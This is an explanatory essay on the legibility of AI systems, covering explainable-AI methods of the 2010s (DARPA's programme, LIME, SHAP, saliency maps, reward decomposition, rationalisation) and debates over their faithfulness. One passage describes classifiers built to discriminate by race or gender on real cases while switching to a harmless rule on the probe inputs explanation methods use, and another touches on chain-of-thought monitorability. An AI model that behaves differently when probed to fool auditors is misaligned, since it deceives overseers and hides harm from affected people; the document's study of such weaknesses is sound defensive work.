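# Legibility of AI systems: running code and the explainable AI of the 2010s

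## What it means for an AI system to be legible

An AI system is legible to the extent that people can find out what it does, what it would do in other cases, and why. Legibility became a pressing problem with machine learning, because a system learns its behaviour from examples and its developers often cannot explain the result. From about 2016, researchers in a field called explainable AI tried to make the decisions of such systems understandable, with DARPA, the American military's research agency, as a prominent funder. AI systems can now write software, so people can instead ask a system for a program that makes the decision, then read the program and run it. One view is that running code is the most examinable thing an AI system can produce. Whether that is right depends on what is being examined, who is examining it, and what they want to know.

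Suppose a shop uses an AI system to decide refunds. If a customer asks for a refund on a kettle and the system answers only "refuse", the owner knows the outcome for that kettle, but not whether the answer would have been different a week earlier or what the next customer will get. If the system instead writes a short program for deciding refunds, which approves any unopened item within thirty days of delivery, the owner can work out the answer for future customers. But the model that wrote the program is no clearer than before, and the owner may still wonder why the limit is thirty days rather than fourteen, because a program doesn't have to record where its numbers came from. The owner can understand the program completely and still know almost nothing about the model or why the program came out as it did.

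### Models, programs and coding agents

The model in this story is a neural network, which consists of many layers of connected simple processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes on its examples, so that performance improves. The report also describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. A language model is a network that has learned to continue text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which such a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". The word "refuse" that a model gives in reply to a customer's message is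 also a continuation of text.

A program's source code is text that people can read and edit, written in a programming language such as Python. To execute the program, a computer translates that text into instructions for its processor and carries them out on particular data, such as the details of one customer's order.

A coding agent uses a neural network to write readable code. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Ordinary software sends a language model the goal and a list of tools, runs whichever tools the model's output calls for, and feeds back the results, repeating this until the agent reaches the goal. In a coding agent, one of the tools executes code, so the agent can write a refund program, run it, get an error and revise it. The owner can read the finished program but not the weights of the network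 that produced it, and may never see the earlier drafts.

### Legible to whom, and about what

Legibility is how much a given reader can find out, with reasonable effort, about what a system does, what it would do in other cases, and why. It depends on the reader and the question as well as the system, so a claim that a system is legible is incomplete unless it specifies both.

Paul Humphreys proposed in 2009 that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) presents this definition alongside a later variant by Durán and Formanek, in which the person lacks access to the steps of the justification. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes from Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque only to particular people, not in itself, and that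 people in different positions need to know different things. Zednik's example is a bank's system for estimating the risk of a loan. The teller has to know which personal data go in and which figure comes out, while the engineer who maintains the system has to know what happens in between. The applicant and an official who checks the system against discrimination law each have other questions. A complete list of the weights would not help the teller or the applicant.

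Recent work on language models measures legibility relative to a particular reader. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. They judge legibility by whether the person who asked the question could follow that text, and reasoning in a different language from the question gets the lowest score. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese whatever language the user had written in, which makes its reasoning less legible to an English-speaking user but not to a reader of Chinese. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), the reader is another model, and part of the measure is whether a weaker model can successfully complete a half-finished piece of reasoning.

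Emmons and colleagues define "legibility" more narrowly than the definition above. On their scale, a chain of thought can earn full marks for legibility even if it is confused or reveals nothing about the final answer. They treat faithfulness, whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer, as a separate matter. A reader can therefore follow every sentence of a legible chain of thought without learning why the system did what it did.

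Legibility is better judged by what a person wants to find out than by whether they understand every layer of a system. Suppose a programmer writes a script in JavaScript and has no idea how a microchip works. Although the script runs on the chip, requiring its author to understand the chip would make hardly anything legible to anybody, because the chip's designer may be just as vague about the physics underneath. If the programmer wants to know which customers get a refund, the script is legible, because reading it gives the answer, provided that the language and the chip behave as documented. The same script is illegible to its author on the question of why it produced a wrong total on one machine last Tuesday if the cause was a faulty memory cell, since reading the code will not reveal the fault.

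In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes how Python's built-in functions for integration accept several types of data and may not treat them as the programmer expects. The functions return a number either way. A programmer who checks the script line by line may never find the mistake, because it comes from a mismatch between what the programmer assumed and what the functions' developers wrote.

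Under this definition, even a bare "refuse" is legible if the question is only what the system decided. That seems right and harmless, but anyone who ranks one kind of output above another has to hold the reader and the question fixed. The definition also needs the words "with reasonable effort", because a patient person with the weights and a pencil could in principle calculate any answer a network would give. Creel makes a similar point about a computer-aided proof with thousands of cases, where each step is open to inspection but inspecting them all could take longer than a human life. A program isn't necessarily legible either. *Glass box learners want to be black box* notes that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, and a program squeezed to its shortest possible length would presumably look that way to most readers.

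### Four neighbouring terms

Several other terms overlap in meaning with "legibility", and Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of them. Some distinctions are still worth keeping, and they are easiest to see in systems that have one property but lack the others.

*Researching AI Legibility through Design* (Lindley, Akmal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes transparency, which means not hiding what is going on, from legibility, which means making it comprehensible. A shop that publishes every weight of the network that decides its refunds is transparent, but a customer who is refused a refund and downloads the file cannot follow it, learn the reason for the refusal, or confirm that the network keeps to the shop's stated policy.

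A rule is interpretable if a person who saw it could follow it directly. A points table on a single sheet of paper is interpretable even if the shop using it locks the sheet in a safe, never gives customers reasons for its decisions, and has never written down what the table should achieve, so there is nothing to check it against.

A system is explainable if someone can supply an account of its decisions. For example, a shop could use a secret neural network to decide on refunds and a second program to send each customer an explanation, such as "refused because the box was open". Outsiders cannot see the network, could not understand it if they did, and cannot tell whether the explanation is true.

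Verifiability does not require insight into how a system works. If a sealed machine takes a large number and returns two factors, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them.

### Models that people can follow and explanations that come afterwards

The difference between the points table and the sentence about the open box is the one that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, placed at the centre of the subject. Some techniques address the question of how the model works. Others address what else the model can tell us, and these produce post-hoc explanations, which leave the model as it is and add an account after the fact. (Lipton's term for a model of the followable kind is "transparent", so the word has a different sense there from Lindley and colleagues'.)

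Lipton divides the followable kind into three. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with blood pressure above some value. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these three headings, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

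The limit of "reasonable time" is there because, Lipton argues, no type of model is intrinsically interpretable. A deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective but suggests that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, and a long program could fall anywhere in it.

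Post-hoc explanations let people keep an accurate model, but they can be plausible without being true. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another put the strategy into words. The second model had learned its phrasing from human players' explanations, so its output could sound right without describing what the first was doing. People's explanations of their own decisions may have the same problem. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that officials attribute to an applicant's "leadership" and that often disguise discrimination, and the forum essay *limits to legibility* proposes that the mind uses one process to reach conclusions and another to justify them. The essay relies largely on introspection, which is weak evidence, but the concern about post-hoc explanations does not depend on its account of the mind being correct.

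The refund program is transparent in Lipton's sense, at least while it is short enough to follow, because the program itself is the rule that decides the cases. If the owner then asks the model why it chose thirty days, the reply is a post-hoc explanation, which may not reflect how the model made the choice.

### Scott's warning

The word "legibility" came to AI from elsewhere. *AI has a legibility problem*, a 2017 Boing Boing post, credits Natalie Jeremijenko with the idea that humans must be able to know why a computer does what it does. In an older and better-known use, the political scientist James C. Scott applied the word to states and the societies they govern.

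Scott summarises the argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. Residents of Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, while the people of Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for locals but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, because several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77. Each naming scheme is legible to a different reader, and Scott does not deny that the official one can save a life.

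The warning is that making something legible can damage it. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, but wild forests were hard to count, so they planted trees of a single species and age in straight rows. Yields were good for most of a century. Then the soil was depleted, and growth and production fell steeply. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside, peasants built houses with fewer of them, which did lasting harm to their health.

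Making an AI system simpler can remove distinctions it needs, and some systems may only look simpler because their complications are hidden. A shop might replace a network that handles two hundred kinds of case with a six-line program that any customer can follow. The shop loses nothing if the network's distinctions were noise, but if some of them mattered, as with goods that arrive broken, the program will handle those cases worse. Reviewers who reward short programs may also get programs whose complications have been moved to where nobody counts them. Scott points out that an outsider who can find the way only with a local guide is open to manipulation by that guide. Someone whose only source on a model is the model's own account of itself is in much the same position.

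### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Even when a program's code is readable and not misleading, there is more than one kind of knowledge to have about it. Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of a particular run.

An algorithm is a general procedure that programmers can write in many languages and in many ways. Knowing the algorithm means knowing the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. People can lose this knowledge even when they wrote every line of the code themselves, as happens with climate models. A climate model combines sub-models of atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers add local fixes that have no basis in theory to make the sub-models work together. The combined model may appear to follow a tidy procedure that, because of the fixes, it no longer follows.

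A person can also know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though they understood the mathematics.

Knowledge of the run covers what happened on one occasion, on one machine, with one set of data. Balloon-borne telescopes fly high enough for cosmic rays to flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the measurements, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal that. The data can also be at fault. Courts use risk scores that often draw on a defendant's number of prior arrests. Where the police arrest people of one race more readily for the same crime, the score carries that bias into sentencing, and the code may show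 no trace of it. Likewise, if the warehouse recorded the wrong delivery date, the refund program will refuse a customer who was entitled to the money, even though its rule is correct.

Creel argues that none of these kinds of knowledge guarantees another, and neural networks support this claim. In a smaller network, at least, someone with the weights and the input can trace the response of every unit through to the final classification. The developers also know how the learning algorithm works. But they don't know the procedure the network has learned, including why it classified this image correctly and how much each unit contributed. Explainable AI set out to supply that knowledge.

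## The explainable AI of the 2010s and how its methods worked

In 2012 a neural network sorted the photographs of the ImageNet contest into categories with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) cites that result but notes that there was "still little insight" into how such networks achieved it, so people had to develop better networks by trial and error.

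For a few years, the opacity of models was mostly a problem for the engineers who built them. It began to affect other people as the models moved into fields such as medicine, where a wrong answer can hurt someone. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the answer the model had to predict. A model that relied on the ID numbers would score well in testing but fail on new patients, and a doctor who saw only its predictions would be unlikely to notice the problem.

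The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted on 27 April 2016, added pressure for explanations. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. People began to speak of a "right to an explanation". Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

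### DARPA's programme

The American military had its own reasons for wanting explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a slide presentation for prospective bidders, cites two recent successes as motivation: Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. The slides describe two people who would have to work with such systems. An intelligence analyst searches a mass of video and other data and must decide which of the system's recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms. An operator sends drones on missions and must decide when to rely on them.

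DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from May 2017 until 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can give a human user their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The rule-based systems of earlier decades could print a trace of their inference steps, but according to Gunning and Aha these traces did not give users the understanding they needed.

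The programme turned its definition into six questions a user should be able to get answered. Two are about a particular decision: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Two more are about when the system succeeds and when it fails. The fifth is "When can I trust you?" The sixth, "How do I correct an error?", was optional, since the slides mark it "perhaps" and list it as extra credit in the evaluation.

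Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. An answer to the first can cover a single case. Saying when a system fails requires knowing something about its behaviour across all the cases it might be given, but most of the methods that became popular explain one decision at a time.

The programme also assumed that more explainable models tend to perform worse. A chart in the slides, which Gunning and Aha reprint, plots learning techniques by performance and explainability. Deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees rank the opposite way. The chart is "notional", meaning that it isn't based on measurements. DARPA wanted to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, and it saw three ways to do so.

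The first, deep explanation, modifies a neural network or adds to it so that its internal features correspond to things a person can name. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could accompany the answer "bicycle" with a list of the parts it had detected as justification. The second, interpretable models, replaces the opaque network with a model that has a readable structure, such as a list of rules. The third, model induction, treats any model as a black box. It varies the input and uses the outputs to infer a simpler model that approximates the original. Gunning and Aha's example is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016.

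### LIME: a simple model near one input

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

Suppose the shop's network estimates the chance of a refund from a customer's message, and its output is 0.2 for "the kettle came late and the box was open". LIME represents the message as a list of words, each either present or absent. It makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random, runs the network on each one, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to these results, counting variants more heavily the closer they are to the original message. In this model each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called its weight, and only a handful of words may have a weight other than zero. If "open"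 has a large negative weight, the explanation presents that word as the main evidence against a refund. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the opaque model and G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones, from which the method selects one member g. The term L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by the number of words it uses. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total smallest. For linear explanations the mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors over the variants z:

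L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The symbol z′ stands for the same variant written as a list of present and absent parts. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Variants far from x therefore get very little weight.

Because LIME needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any model that someone can run. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared almost only in the atheism posts.

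They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

An explanation can be useful in this way without being faithful in general, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They ran LIME on two kinds of classifier so simple that they knew which words mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, although LIME is least needed for models this simple. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases in which LIME must fail. One is a model that classifies sepia photographs as retro, because no single patch of the picture is responsible.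 Another is a model whose behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the input, because no linear model will fit it.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed helping people judge a whole model by showing them a small set of explained examples that together cover the most influential features. This partly answers DARPA's question about when to trust a system, but it depends on the examples being typical of the inputs the system will receive.

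### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

LIME's users have to choose some settings by judgement, such as the size of the neighbourhood, and different choices can give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered explanations that add together a base value and one term for each feature of the input. They showed that only one set of terms meets three reasonable requirements. The sum must equal the model's prediction. The term for a missing feature must be zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes more than before, whatever the other features are, its term must not fall.

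Those terms are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others are unknown. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i joins S. The first bracket weights this change so that the sum equals the average change over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

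Take a network that gives the chance of a refund from two features: whether the box is open and whether the customer is late. For a customer who is late with an open box, suppose the averages are these:

| Features with known values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Box open | 0.40 |
| Customer late | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.10 |

With two features, each weight is one half. The open box lowers the output by 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.60 to 0.40) and by 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.50 to 0.10), so its share is −0.30. Lateness lowers the output by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is −0.20. The two shares add up to −0.50, the difference between the average of 0.60 and this customer's 0.10.

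The customer now knows that the open box counted for more than the delay, but can't tell from the shares whether a closed box would have led to a refund, or how many days late is too late. The shares are averages over many comparisons, and answering "Why not something else?" usually requires one specific comparison.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because M features form 2 to the power M sets, which is more than a billion for thirty features. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer approximations, one of which is LIME's regression with particular weights. Most models also cannot accept an input with a missing value. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. This can produce combinations that no real case has, such as a parcel with a delivery date earlier than its order date.

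In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that decided realistic cases on race or gender alone, but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked like one of the artificial variants both methods depend on. For most cases, the explanations then ranked a harmless feature as most important, even though the classifiers still discriminated against people in the actual data. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

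The attack shows that LIME and SHAP explanations partly describe how a model behaves on inputs that never occur. It requires a dishonest builder, so it isn't evidence that the two methods usually mislead. But a regulator who can only send inputs to a company's model and look at the outputs would be unwise to treat an explanation that shows no bias as proof that the model is fair.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

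Someone who can look inside the network can get an explanation faster by using calculus. A saliency map is a picture of the input image in which the bright pixels are those that most affect the network's answer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, which computes the score for "dog" by multiplying each pixel's value by a weight and adding up the results. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters.

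A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear formula approximates its score S:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient, which contains, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all these rates, using the same operation that training uses to adjust weights. The brightness of a pixel in the map is the size of its gradient. In a colour image, it is the largest of the sizes for the pixel's colour channels.

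Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only on labels, not locations. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's contest, which was trained on locations. So the maps contain information about where an object is, but they don't necessarily show which parts of the picture the network relied on. A map that outlines a dog will look right to a human viewer whether or not the network relied on that part of the picture.

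Researchers then developed variants, often with attention to how the pictures looked. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values on the way back through the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test for such methods. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made the map again. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the network learned.

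Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works on the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, no longer matched those in the original maps. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter with no learning, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it.

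Their second test randomised the labels instead. They trained a network to memorise arbitrary labels for handwritten digits, so it could not have learned what distinguishes a nought from other digits. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Two papers from 2021 qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reported that the maps from all the methods that leave gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. The test is best treated as a minimum requirement. A method that fails it on a given task is no use for finding the network's faults on that task, and a method that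 passes may still be wrong, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

Even a correct saliency map shows only where in the picture the evidence lies, not what the network does with it. Rudin shows two maps of a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same, although one gives the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

### Explaining actions

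The drone operator needs explanations of actions, and the reason for an action is often its later effects. Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards. In each state, such an agent estimates the total future reward of each available action, called the action's Q-value, and takes the action with the highest value. Q-values of 12 for swerving and 5 for driving straight on show that the agent will swerve, but they don't explain why.

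Researchers also used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed this work on agents that play Atari games and judged that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They tested some of the explanations by changing elements of the games, and concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for showing whether they are true. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes most such work as exploratory, with people inspecting a few maps from a single agent by eye.

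Reward decomposition keeps separate what training normally adds together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a car in a racing game that swerves, either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. They divide the reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a Q-value for each type c, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

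for every state s and action a. Swerving might then beat driving straight on by 9 points for avoided crashes and lose to it by 2 points for progress, which makes up the difference of 7 and shows that the obstacle was the reason. Some games have more than ten types of reward. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, whose core is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

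They tested the method in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the true values exactly. Two learning algorithms produced estimates very close to the true values. A third estimated the value of each type of reward as though the agent would choose all later actions for that reward alone. Its agent ended up directly below the treasure, walking into a wall until time ran out. The separate values showed why. The value of hitting the wall was estimated for gold as though the agent would then go and collect gold, and for treasure as though it would return for the treasure. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the game, so it appeared to forfeit the gold.

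People use explanations, among other things, to understand why an agent did something and to predict what it will do next. In this case, the component values faithfully explained the agent's choice because they determined it, but they were false as a forecast of its next action.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues found a milder version in an agent for a simple strategy game. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly forces even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned from a period of partly random play. Eight of the study's 124 participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the reward values. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several later projects combined reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

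Ehsan, Harrison, Riedl and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *Rationalization*. They explained an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and called this a rationalisation. They acknowledged that it might not reflect how the agent really decided. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. From 225 pairs of actions and remarks, they wrote a grammar that generates similar sentences, and they trained a translation network to turn a game situation and a move into such a sentence. One of the results explains that the frog had to "wait patiently for a break" in the obstacles.

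The network produced the appropriate kind of sentence in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map, whereas always choosing the most common kind would have succeeded in 17% to 20%. Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 adults videos of three robots that moved identically. One robot gave rationalisations, another announced its moves, and the third displayed numbers. Participants preferred the first, and one said that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

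"Appropriate" here means that the sentence fits the situation on the screen. The translation network receives the state before the move, the move itself and the state after it, but nothing from inside the agent. Two agents that made the same move for different reasons would therefore get the same explanation, and so would an agent with random weights that happened to make that move. By design, a rationalisation would fail any test like the one Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps. That may be acceptable for building rapport, which was among the aims, but someone trying to find out why a drone turned left would be worse off with a rationale than with no explanation if they mistook it for the actual reason. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) later varied the network's input to produce different styles of rationale, and *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) calls the first phase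 of the work an existence proof that generating rationales is technically feasible.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued that post-hoc explanation was a mistake for high-stakes decisions, and that people should use interpretable models instead. One of her reasons was that such explanations can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

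A simple model can match another model's outputs without using the same inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

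An explanation can be accurate but incomplete, so the claim that explanations must be wrong goes too far. "With a closed box you would have got the refund" can be exactly true of a network while leaving out nearly everything else about it, and anyone able to run the network can check it. Explanations of this form name the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Rudin considers them and finds them generally insufficient when the stakes are high, partly because the smallest change may differ from one person to another. The objection about imitation is harder to answer, and it applies to any method that judges an explanation only by how well its outputs match the model's.

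Rudin also disputes DARPA's trade-off. She says the chart depicts a myth, since it wasn't based on data, and reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed errors in the data.

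The best-known example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. In that county, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype each factor 1% of the time, over half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

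CORELS finds such a list by minimising the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for every rule. With λ at 0.01, the list includes an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are hard to solve computationally in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin addresses several objections to replacing black boxes with interpretable models. Companies cannot easily sell a model that fits on an index card, and Rudin sees no remedy except regulation, such as a ban on black boxes in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Some people say secrecy stops applicants from gaming the system. Rudin answers that a well-designed score improves only when the thing it measures improves. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise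 to build, but considers this justified when liberty or health is at stake.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already given a different kind of reason in 2016. They said that many of the most accurate classifiers were not interpretable, and that a method that explains any model lets people compare them all. Lundberg and Lee likewise accept that a simple model is its own best explanation, but say that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets.

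Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different data in mind. Rudin's evidence is strong for tabular data, such as ages and prior offences, and much weaker for photographs and text. For computer vision, Rudin claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy, and nobody has offered a three-rule list that tells wolves from huskies. Where such a list does exist, it is already a short program that anyone could write in a few lines of Python and run on a new case.

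Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use the post-hoc methods but are aware of their weaknesses. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test to its own saliency maps, and *SHLIME* (2025) tries to protect LIME and SHAP against the attack by Slack and colleagues. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) recommends reward decomposition to engineers who train agents.

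## Whether explanations helped the people who used them

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the person who reads it. Suppose the shop's clerks see the network's verdict on each refund, along with a SHAP breakdown of the reasons, and may overrule it. They may like having the breakdown, get better at predicting the network's verdicts, or make better decisions by following the network when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Being able to predict that the network will refuse a refund isn't enough to make a good decision, because the clerk still has to work out whether the refund should be refused.

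Studies have measured how explanations affect people's trust, understanding and task performance, and the results often disagree. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes such inconsistencies. People's own reports are the least informative measure because, as *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out, people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants reported more understanding and more trust when they read a language model's explanations of XAI visualisations than when they saw the visualisations alone. The rise in perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust, so if participants were wrong about how well they understood, their extra trust had little other basis.

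People can even prefer what helps them less. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people coped best with an AI's wrong predictions in the conditions they least preferred and least trusted. They took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging what it said. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) mentions a similar result, in which users preferred the decision aid they did worse with.

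### DARPA's user studies

DARPA's teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked alone, many of them on paid-task sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that didn't. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

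The slides state these lessons but don't give the size of the effects. The lesson about difficulty makes sense, because a breakdown only adds reading for a clerk who can see at a glance that a refund is due. Motivation matters too. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people accepted fewer of an AI's mistakes when they had more to gain from engaging with it.

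Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained a classifier's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing similar images from the classifier's training data. Radiologists who used the tool were better at predicting the classifier's answer than at telling whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

The programme also produced a clear success. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game based on StarCraft II in which players defended a base and could choose whether to let an AI help. The team had deliberately given the AI faults. For example, it stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. They learned when to leave it switched off, and some lured enemies out of the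 bottom left quadrant so they could keep using it.

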